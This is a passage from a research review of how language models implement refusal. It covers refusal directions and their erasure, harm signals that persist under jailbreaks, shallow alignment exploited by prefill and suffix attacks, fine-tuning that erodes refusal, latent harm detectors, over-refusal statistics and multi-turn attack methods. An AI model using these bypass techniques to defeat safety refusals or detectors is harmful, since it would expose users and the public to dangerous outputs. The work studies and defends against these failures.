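Removing parts of the model gives stronger evidence. Disabling any one of the 336 attention heads left refusal intact, and so did disabling an entire attention layer in most cases. More drastic removal stopped refusals only by turning the output into gibberish. A 14-billion-parameter model from another developer gave a similar result. In these models, refusal doesn't seem to depend on any one attention head or layer.

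This conclusion has limits. In SmolLM2, another small model, the probe did no better than the best direction. Kwon didn't test individual neurons or sparse autoencoder features, so a compact mechanism could still exist among them. Kwon's main tests of directions tried to restore refusal during an attack, whereas Arditi and colleagues tried to remove it from ordinary replies. A direction could succeed at one task and fail at the other.

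### Do the accounts conflict?

Many parts of a model can contribute to a single signal that controls refusal. Reblitz-Richardson measured which parts of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, write this signal. The largest contribution from any attention head was only 12% of the heads' total effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The MLPs, the other part of each layer, also contributed substantially. Yet erasing one direction reduced refusal from 25% to zero and left the model's accuracy at moral judgement almost unchanged. The starting rate was low, so this is a modest test of the direction. The result still shows why disabling one head may have no effect when erasing a direction works, since the direction combines contributions from all the heads.

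The 3,000 connections in Qwen are consistent with this, since they are a small share of the network but far too many to call a single component. How compact refusal looks depends on whether a researcher counts the parts that produce the signal or the directions that carry it.

A shared core is also compatible with one control direction, because if most refusals activate the same features, the sum of those features' directions could act as that direction. The specialised features would then determine the wording. The results from Gemma largely fit this explanation. The specialised features may also be able to cause refusal by themselves, as the separate effects on harmful requests and questions about the model's instructions suggest, but this is unresolved.

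The claim that a single direction controls refusal conflicts with the claim that a cone of independent directions does, at least for refusals of harmful requests. If the cone account is right, a second direction should be able to produce refusal without the first. A researcher could test this by erasing the first direction throughout the network and then steering along a second. If the model refuses again, the second direction works independently. If it refuses only when the first direction can reappear in later layers, the two directions probably trigger the same mechanism in different ways.

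The answer would also affect defences that spread refusal over more directions to make it harder to remove. If those directions all act through one later signal, they add little protection, because an attacker could erase that signal instead.

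## Does a model still recognise harm when it does not refuse?

The small open models that researchers have examined often still recognise a request as harmful while they answer it. "Recognise" here means that a model's internal vectors separate harmful requests from harmless ones in a way that can affect what it writes, and does not imply awareness. In many cases this separation is weaker or missing, and some jailbreaks seem to remove it along with the refusal.

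### Why a refusal rate can't answer the question

When a chat model writes a forged doctor's note, it may have processed the request as one for an ordinary letter, or it may have recognised the forgery but not refused. The user gets the same note either way, so a refusal rate does not distinguish the two cases.

A model may fail to refuse a harmful prompt because its representation of harm has broken down, or because the representation is intact but doesn't lead to a refusal. Zhang and colleagues point out that these failures need different remedies. The first requires more or better safety data, while the second requires repairing the connection between the representation and the refusal. They tried to tell the two apart for encoded prompts by reading the models' internal vectors, but withdrew the result because their probe wasn't reliable enough.

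Chance can also stop a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that models refuse when they always pick the most likely next token, and sampled ten replies to each with much more randomness. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38% of these prompts got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. The model processed the prompt identically each time, so a failure to recognise harm can't explain why some replies complied and others didn't.

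### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction with that at the last chat-template token after it. Both vectors can draw on the whole request.

Models refuse harmful requests less often when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. Llama-3-8B refused 96.0% of harmful requests with the tokens and 58.9% without them. The drop was smaller for Llama-2-7B (100% to 85.3%) and Qwen2-7B (98.0% to 81.3%). This suggests that much of the refusal signal forms after the instruction has ended, though a prompt without its usual template is also unfamiliar to the model, which could weaken refusal by itself.

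To see what each position represents, the researchers averaged the vectors for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They scored any other vector $h$ by which average, $\mu$, it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

A vector with cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.3, the difference between them, and belongs with the first group. Harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused are informative because they separate harm from refusal. At the end of the instruction, these harmful requests still mostly resembled the harmful group, and these harmless requests resembled the harmless group. At the end of the template, the pattern was reversed, so the vectors there grouped requests by whether the model refused them.

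### The reply-inversion test

Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also tested for causes. They subtracted average activations to get a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. This is weak evidence that the model represents two separate concepts, because the directions come from similar sets of prompts at different positions, and a model may encode the same information differently at each position.

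Steering towards refusal couldn't separate them either. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3-8B refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The researchers therefore needed a task in which more harm should lead to a "yes" and more refusal to a "no":

1. They took a harmless instruction, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
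2. Without steering, the model should reply "No", which is correct and is also a word typical of refusals.
3. When they added the harmfulness direction, replies began to change to "Certainly".
4. When they added the refusal direction, replies generally stayed at "No".

The same test also covered harmful instructions, where the correct reply is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

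Adding one direction moved the reply towards "Certainly", while adding the other kept it at "No". Subtracting the second direction tended to produce "Certainly". If both directions were estimates of one signal, adding either should have moved the reply the same way. The researchers changed only the model's internal state, not the text, so differences in wording can't explain the result.

However, the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, and the refusal direction to every token of the prompt. The refusal direction could therefore have pushed the reply towards "No" even if it had also changed the model's assessment of harm. When they added it only to the tokens before the question in Qwen2, it had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that the refusal direction changed the assessment without this showing in the reply, though the direction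 may do little at those positions.

The test has also had mixed results in other work. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction changed 33% of replies from a larger Qwen model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it changed 23% of replies at first, but none in a repeat that matched the strength of the steering to that of random directions. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama.

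Other studies support at least a partial separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that, in a multilingual model, the change accompanying a refusal is almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. The harm signal is shared across languages, which could explain how a model detects harm about equally well in several languages but refuses unevenly. *HARC* (2026) finds that the overlap between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer and, in Llama-3.1-8B, is smallest in the late layers. Kwon is more sceptical, and dropped a claim that the two are separate after finding that over-refusals had exaggerated the difference.

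### What survives an attack

Zhao and colleagues applied their harm and refusal scores to successful jailbreaks. Adversarial suffixes and elaborate role-play prompts generally lowered the refusal score, but the harm score stayed high in some cases. Persuasive rewording, which presents a harmful request as legitimate, sometimes made the harm score negative as well. In those cases the model seems to have treated the request as harmless, so repairing the link between recognising harm and refusing wouldn't help.

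Fine-tuning left more of the harm signal in place. Models fine-tuned on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores for those requests hardly changed. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) likewise finds that harmful and harmless content remains easier to separate during multi-turn attacks than refusal-related signals.

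The ability to write a harmful answer may be separate from both recognising harm and refusing. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights involved in harmful answers left models able to detect and explain harm. It also found that models could lose either refusal or the ability to write such answers while keeping the other.

### Moral judgement forms before refusal

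If recognition and refusal are separate, they may also form at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson tested a related idea on OLMo-3, whose developer has released copies from many points in its training. The study measured moral content, such as whether a story describes a kind act or a neutral one, which is a broader category than harmful requests.

Pretraining produced three directions that separate moral from neutral text. Their cosine similarity to their final pretrained form rose from 0.869 early in pretraining to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and they stayed there through later training.

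The refusal direction, by contrast, seems to have formed mostly during post-training. Reblitz-Richardson compared harmful and harmless requests in the base model to find a precursor, and its cosine with the finished model's refusal direction was only 0.155. That is above chance, since random directions with a similar spread exceeded 0.070 only 5% of the time. But the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the last part of pretraining, so the precursor wasn't gradually turning into the refusal direction.

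This result and Arditi and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction already distinguished harmful from harmless requests in base models can both hold, because a base model could separate the two groups mainly along one direction and slightly along another. The cosine may also be low partly because Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal at a template token that acquires its role only in post-training.

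When Reblitz-Richardson erased OLMo-3's refusal direction, the model's accuracy at moral judgement fell by just one scenario out of 48. It had refused only 25% of the requests beforehand, partly because the test included borderline ones. A second test used only harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Moral scenarios judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
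| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

After its refusal direction was erased, Llama kept about half its refusals and misjudged seven of the 36 scenarios it had previously judged correctly. Erasing random directions left its accuracy at about 75%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. At half strength, the edit lowered accuracy by 8 points while the refusal rate was still 90%. The edit damages something that refusal and moral judgement share in this model. On GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction removed refusal without making the text incoherent.

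Even in OLMo-3, the separation may be incomplete. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson erased a direction linked to moral judgement at a single layer, and the refusal rate rose from 62% to 74%. Erasing the refusal direction in the same way raised it to 78%, although some requests switched from refusal to compliance. So the result depends on both the direction and the method used to erase it.

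### What does the refusal decision use?

Reblitz-Richardson's main causal test took pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied parts of the model's internal state from one to the other. If refusal depends on moral content, copying only that content should reproduce much of the effect of copying everything. The share reproduced with $k$ moral directions is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}}$$

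This share rose from 0.05 with one direction to 0.66 with sixteen for moral judgement. For refusal, it rose to 0.27 with three directions, then fell to 0.24 with sixteen. A single direction for harm reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a narrow harm signal and makes little use of the model's wider moral knowledge.

The test used 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for a related comparison between judgement and refusal includes zero difference. The detailed causal result also covers just one model. Llama gave a different result, with shares of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, which suggests that its refusals draw on broad moral content. The Qwen result was inconclusive.

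### When the answer must be a letter

The moral scenarios were forced-choice questions, and this format can itself suppress refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version by removing the answer options and rewording questions where necessary, then gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

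The models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, even the questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They answered these correctly about as often as questions they never refused, which shows that the knowledge was available in both formats.

The instruction to reply with only a letter caused most of the difference. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, adding this instruction cut the probability of a typical refusal opening from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice had a much smaller effect.

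The researchers then tracked the likely next token at each layer. With open-ended questions, the opening of a refusal gradually became more likely. With multiple-choice questions, the correct letter became likely over a few layers in the middle of the network, and the opening of a refusal never became likely. In Llama, the vectors for frequently refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when the questions were open-ended. The similarity fell to about 0.04 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless text.

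The researchers disabled ten attention heads that contribute to choosing a letter, to test whether making that choice actively suppresses refusal. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect. These results support the idea that choosing a letter and refusing compete, but most of the refusal didn't return, and in Qwen none of it did.

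A high score on a multiple-choice hazard test is evidence that a model has hazardous knowledge, but it is little evidence of whether the model would refuse to explain the same material. A low score does not show that a model refuses well, because it may lack the knowledge. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend pairing these tests with open-ended ones. In a study of abliteration, for instance, the multiple-choice score could show whether the model kept its knowledge after the edit, but only open-ended questions could show whether it still refused.

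The study doesn't show whether the models recognised the questions as harmful, because the researchers measured the refusal direction and not a separate harm signal. A model might also reasonably answer with a letter where it would decline to explain, since a letter tells the user less.

### Could a detector use the harm signal?

If a harm signal survives when refusal fails, a provider could use it to detect and block harmful requests. This needs little extra computation, because the model computes the vectors anyway. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which averages the harm score across layers and flags a request if the result is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. The table gives the share of cases that each labelled correctly, with Latent Guard first.

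| Test cases | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful persuasion jailbreaks | 42% / 0% | 65% / 7% | 75% / 18% |
| Successful role-play jailbreaks | 100% / 76% | 100% / 50% | 54% / 91% |
| Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | 94% / 46% | 59% / 37% | 55% / 59% |
| Harmless requests refused | 100% / 84% | 79% / 50% | 92% / 50% |

Latent Guard did better in most comparisons, but the third row limits the claim that models recognise the harm in requests they answer. For Llama-3 and Qwen2, the signal marked fewer than 60% of these requests as harmful. Some of the requests it missed may be mild enough that the label is debatable, and a different threshold might catch more.

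On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version of the detector caught between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category of harm. Adding a few examples from the relevant category raised this to between 83% and 95%. This fits the researchers' finding that harmfulness directions vary considerably between categories, while refusal directions are much more alike. A detector built from requests about fraud may miss hate speech, even if the model would refuse both.

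Other detectors have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests exceeded 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. The study concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that such probes can detect cyber misuse of Google's models with little compute, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Cyber misuse is especially hard to detect because many legitimate cybersecurity requests closely resemble harmful ones.

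*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests detectors on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, because a probe may respond to topic or vocabulary instead of harm. It keeps the detection threshold set on the original data. The paper also warns that decoding a signal doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the signal and observe a change in behaviour, as in the reply-inversion test.

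A detector can work without this proof if it stays accurate on new requests and under attack. The proof matters more for defences that try to strengthen refusal by tying it to the harm signal, as *HARC* proposes. If the model doesn't use the signal, the developer has to create that connection.

Whether a harm detector can help also depends on who runs the model. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted model could keep a detector running after refusal has weakened. This might work, since harm scores stayed stable after fine-tuning. But that fine-tuning wasn't designed to evade a detector, and customers who knew about one might train against it. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the detector out.

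## Why does safety training leave refusal fragile?

Safety training leaves refusal fragile partly because it mostly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls this shallow alignment. Post-training makes openings such as "I cannot" very likely after a harmful request, but it has much less effect on what the model writes if the reply has already begun some other way. For example, if a user asks for a forged doctor's note and the reply already begins "Dear Sir or Madam", the model may go on to finish the note.

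### Measuring depth token by token

To measure this, the researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. A chat model and the base model it came from both read each answer one token at a time. At each position $k$, the researchers compared the two models' predictions for the next token using the KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

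Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the two models make the same prediction.

In an invented example, the next token either starts a refusal or doesn't. If the chat model gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 at the first position and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence between the two models is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.04 respectively twenty tokens later, the divergence is about 0.001. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

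The opening words of a reply alone can make a model look safe. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with a refusal phrase reduced this to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, because the base model had already learned from ordinary text that help seldom follows a refusal.

Qi and colleagues suggest that training settles for this shortcut because it rarely covers anything else. People who write example refusals start refusing at the first word. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are few harmful continuations left to penalise. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

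$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training cuts the probability of an answer's first token to 0.001, the whole answer is very unlikely, even if the model would complete it 90% of the time after that token.

### Which failures this explains

The clearest case is the prefill attack, which forces the start of the reply. Llama-2's chat model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Adversarial suffixes exploit the same weakness less directly, since they are usually optimised only to make an agreeable opening likely. Shallow alignment would also explain why sampling many replies to one request sometimes produces a harmful answer, since a few of the replies happen to start differently.

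These failures fit the account, but a better test is to make the alignment deeper and see whether they become rarer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Prefill attacks then succeeded less than 5% of the time. This result is partly to be expected, because the training used the same kind of opening as the attack. The success rate of adversarial suffixes on the same requests also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4%, which is more informative because the training included no suffixes. The model's general usefulness hardly changed.

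Depth doesn't explain every jailbreak. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this deeper training against AutoDAN, an automated attack that disguises requests in fluent text. The attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the original model. Some persuasive jailbreaks seem to make a model classify a disguised request as harmless, and a model that does so would not be expected to refuse at any point in its response.

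### How far into a reply can training reach?

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the deeper training holds up when replies start with harmful text of increasing length. A harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in ordinary chat models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. After 500 tokens, Gemma with the deeper training still refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original Gemma refused almost none. The training helped well beyond the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues had covered, but its effect weakened as the harmful text grew longer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, kept refusing for longer than most models, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

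Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried to strengthen refusal by changing the order of training examples. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to raise the probability of the safe reply relative to the unsafe one. Standard DPO presents the pairs in random order. Their version starts with pairs where the untrained model's reply is already close to the safe one, and adds harder pairs in three stages. Each new stage uses the model from the previous stage as the reference point for measuring change.

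They measured how much training suppressed each token $y_t$ of an unsafe reply:

$$\delta(t) = \log p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Between positions 20 and 100, the mean was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version, averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after standard DPO and about 8,100 times after the staged version.

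Kumar and colleagues call this deeper alignment. It is deeper in absolute terms, but suppression over the whole reply also rose about threefold, so the effect seems to have grown everywhere rather than moved towards later tokens. Standard DPO had also suppressed later tokens considerably, which suggests that safety training doesn't inevitably produce shallow alignment. DPO may avoid the worst of it because it trains on complete unsafe replies. A model that has drifted further from its starting point may assign lower probabilities to many kinds of text, so a comparison with harmless replies would show how much of the suppression is specific to unsafe text.

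The staged version did improve behaviour. Prefill attacks succeeded 29% of the time instead of 42% on Llama-3-8B, 24% instead of 60% on Qwen3-8B, and 15% instead of 34% on Yi-1.5-9B, with almost no over-refusal on XSTest. Abliteration had removed these models' original refusals before the experiment, so the figures show what this training can build from scratch rather than how much it would add to a developer's full post-training.

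### A signal that outlasts the refusal

A model that continues a harmful reply may still carry information that the reply is harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. A linear probe on the model's internal vector at that marker separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, and it still detected nearly all harmful replies up to 2,500 tokens in. The same information was much harder to read at the reply's ordinary tokens.

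The marker also changed what the models wrote. When the researchers inserted it after 500 tokens of harmful text and let Gemma-2-9B continue, the model refused in 79% to 94% of cases, whereas it almost never refused without the marker. Post-training repeatedly pairs this marker with the choice between answering and refusing, so inserting it seems to recreate the conditions in which the model learned to refuse. This supports the idea that refusal is tied to a particular place in the conversation.

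The model may not have recognised the harm when it began to answer, since several hundred tokens of harmful text contain far more evidence than the request alone. In the study's measurements, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart right after the prompt and became easier to distinguish as the reply went on. A provider could therefore use the marker to check a reply while the model is still writing it.

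### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

The size of a training update depends partly on the probability the model assigns to each token in the training data. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.7$, whereas one with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. Llama-2's chat model assigns a high probability to beginning helpful replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The responses in many task datasets begin directly with the answer, so their first few tokens produce unusually large updates.

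Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning updates to the opening tokens of responses also disturb the openings of refusals. They fine-tuned a model on summaries of dialogues, with no harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 updates, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. Most of the increase therefore occurred while the updates to the opening tokens were largest.

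To limit it, they reduced the updates for tokens whose probabilities had already moved far from the original model's. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$, its next update is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + (p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})^{\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stricter constraint. For a token that has gone from 0.1 to 0.4, $w$ is 0.12 when $\beta$ is 2 and 0.93 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The researchers applied the strict version to the first five tokens and left later ones almost free. They also tried a gradual start, in which the first updates are small and grow over time. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered after each kind of fine-tuning.

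| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gradual start only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

For harmless data, a gradual start was enough to prevent most of the damage. The constraint alone did not prevent the damage from training on the summaries, probably because it only takes effect after the probabilities have begun to move. This fits the idea that accidental erosion comes from abrupt early updates. The constraint was essential for harmful data, where a gradual start made no difference because the data teaches the model to comply. A strict constraint on every token also preserved refusal, but the model learned almost nothing from a set of mathematics problems.

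Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always erode refusal. In the same study, Gemma-7B went from answering 1.8% of harmful requests to at most 2.9% after fine-tuning on any of three harmless datasets. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of refusal after Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. But training that deepens refusal, so that a model can still refuse partway through a harmful reply, can be easy to undo. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma trained this way on replies that already contained 100 harmful tokens. Its refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% after 50 updates on ordinary instructions. The probe at the inserted marker still detected over 99% of these replies after 1,000 updates.

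Wang and colleagues constrain particular words instead of particular positions. They compared a chat model with its base model on safe replies to harmful requests, and picked the 50 tokens whose average probability had risen most. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". During fine-tuning, they add a penalty when the new model's probabilities for these tokens diverge from the original chat model's:

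$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\right)_{\text{50 tokens}}$$

All other tokens can change freely, so the model should still learn its new task.

The evidence that safety depends on these words is weaker than it looks. Making them more likely cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, but a model pushed towards "I cannot" might also refuse harmless requests, and the test included none. Blocking the words raised attack success only to 41.5%. The study also reports a rate of just 3.0% for the chat model on the same benchmark, so this test, which started at 33.5%, probably used the base model.

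The defence still worked well when 10% of the news data was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success on StrongREJECT from 1.6% to 83.7%. The constraint on the first five tokens held it to 16.9%, and the penalty on 50 words held it to 5.8%, with about the same accuracy at sorting news. The choice of words helped but wasn't the main reason. A penalty on the whole vocabulary gave an attack success rate of 36.7%, and limiting the penalty to the chosen words and weighting them by importance reduced this to 18.9%. The rate fell to 6.7% when the researchers also computed the original model's predictions without the user's request, which kept harmful training examples from distorting them. Such methods may not withstand a determined attempt to remove refusal, because someone who controls the training can omit the penalty.

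### Three ways to train a refusal

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported on whether the training method affects how refusal works inside a model. They compared three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each trained in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate example replies. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added, before each decision, written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. Preference optimisation, using a method called ORPO, taught them to favour a safe reply over an unsafe one.

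The table gives the results for Gemma. StrongREJECT here has 420 harmful prompts, most disguised by one of six jailbreak styles, and WildJailbreak has 2,000 adversarial prompts.

| Training | StrongREJECT: attacks succeeded | WildJailbreak: attacks succeeded | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Reasoning-augmented | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
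| Preference optimisation | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Reasoning stops most attacks on StrongREJECT with almost no over-refusal on XSTest, which looks like the best compromise on those two benchmarks, but the same model failed on more than a third of WildJailbreak. Reasoning about harm only helps if it reaches the right conclusion. In one case, Llama wrote in its reasoning that a request for disguised misinformation was safe, and then complied.

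Preference optimisation also gave the lowest attack success on StrongREJECT for the other two models, although its lead over reasoning on Qwen was within the margin of error. The results for over-refusal were less consistent across the three methods. Llama refused the fewest harmless prompts with preference optimisation (34.4%) and the most with supervised fine-tuning (59.6%), while Qwen refused the fewest with reasoning (24.0%).

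The training data were only partly matched, although Nguyen and colleagues describe them as matched. Supervised and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning both used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Preference optimisation needs pairs of replies, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts built from the safety data. A larger share of safety examples could by itself make a model harder to attack, so the method may not account for all of the fall in attack success. The comparison between the two kinds of fine-tuning is less confounded.

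### The proposed trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should satisfy three conditions, and that no method in their study satisfied all of them:

- refusal shouldn't depend on a few parts of the network;
- strengthening safety shouldn't damage the model's other abilities;
- developers should be able to correct the model's safety behaviour with small, local changes.

The first and third conditions can conflict. If many parts of a model contribute equally to refusal, disabling one does little to weaken it, but refusal is also hard to improve by adjusting a single part. In Gemma, both after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation, refusal was spread fairly evenly over the parts tested, and steering one attention head brought no useful improvement. Steering the preference-optimised model away from refusal across several layers did reduce its over-refusal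 from 31.6% to 20.4%, with little change in attack success.

The version of Gemma trained to reason was easier to correct than the version given supervised fine-tuning. Steering towards refusal at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest cut attack success on WildJailbreak by 18.8 percentage points in the reasoning model and 8 points in the supervised one. However, the reasoning model needs more computation because it writes out its reasoning before each reply. It also answered only about 42% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, against about 53% for the supervised model.

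The study shows that three methods didn't meet all three goals on models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, not that the goals can't all be met, as the word "trilemma" suggests. The researchers also apply the second condition inconsistently, defining it as steering towards safety without losing ability but then judging that preference optimisation fails it because of over-refusal. Steering barely changed the preference-trained Gemma's score on the knowledge questions, so that model meets the condition as first defined.

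### Few tokens, few components or the training objective?

Some researchers attribute this fragility to how few components are involved in refusal. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that traces safety in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, and another that bypassed it through a single neuron. If concentration were the main cause, models that spread refusal more evenly should resist attacks better. The results for Llama tend to support this. After supervised fine-tuning, one attention head had a strong effect against refusal. After the other two training methods, that head's effect was weaker and the model was less vulnerable.

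In Gemma, spreading refusal evenly was not enough to stop jailbreaks. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both spread it evenly, but attacks on the StrongREJECT benchmark succeeded 31.0% of the time against one of the resulting models and never against the other. Even distribution might still protect against someone who edits the weights, which this study didn't test.

The few-token account has better causal support. Training on later tokens made prefill and suffix attacks less effective, and protecting the first five tokens preserved refusal when Llama-2 was fine-tuned on harmful data. But protecting those tokens doesn't work reliably on other models. Wang and colleagues found that with 10% harmful data mixed into mathematics problems, this protection left attack success at 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, while their penalty on 50 words reduced it to 1%. Training on later tokens, however,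 barely affected the attack that disguises requests in fluent text.

The training objective could be what makes refusal shallow or concentrated in the first place, so it doesn't really compete with these explanations. But it can't be the whole cause. Kumar and colleagues more than halved the success of prefill attacks on Qwen3-8B by changing the order of the examples and the reference model, while keeping the DPO loss and the data the same. In OLMo-3, where post-training builds most of the refusal direction from scratch, the result may also depend on which situations the training covers as much as on its objective.

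Nguyen and colleagues have released their models, so a more direct test is possible. Measuring the KL divergence at each token would show whether preference optimisation made refusal deeper in Gemma than supervised fine-tuning did. If so, depth could explain why two models with similarly distributed refusal differ so much under attack. If refusal is equally shallow in both models, their different training data would become a more likely explanation.

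## Does refusal weaken over a conversation?

A conversation can weaken or strengthen refusal. Researchers have used multi-turn attacks to get harmful answers from models that usually refuse to give them, though the reported success rates depend heavily on the judge and on how many messages the attacker may send. In an experiment with harmless opinion questions, some commercial models answered more often after a larger request that they usually declined, while others answered less often.

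### Harmless messages with a harmful aim

A chat model reads the whole conversation before each reply. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the reply at turn $t$ as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $M$ is the model, $q_t$ is the user's latest message and $H_{t-1}$ is everything that came before it. The same message can therefore get an answer in one conversation and a refusal in another.

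Safety checks that read one message at a time can miss a harmful request spread over several messages. In an attempt to forge a doctor's note, for example, each message might be one that a clinic's receptionist could reasonably send, so only the whole exchange would reveal the aim. The whole exchange is hard to judge too, because honest users also work towards what they want over several messages.

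The literature describes three broad kinds of attack. Gradual escalation starts from a harmless topic and moves towards a harmful one in small steps. Split intent divides a harmful aim into parts that each look innocent. In feedback-driven refinement, the attacker, often another language model, uses each reply to decide what to send next, so even a refusal provides information. Many published attacks combine these approaches.

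### Success depends on the judge

*MultiBreak* contains 10,389 conversations with two to six user messages each, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. The researchers trained language models to write the conversations, tested them on several other models and kept the conversations that worked reliably. They then trained the writing models on these successes and repeated the process. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so they don't adapt to the replies.

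The table shows the share of conversations that succeeded at least once in one attempt and in ten, according to two judges.

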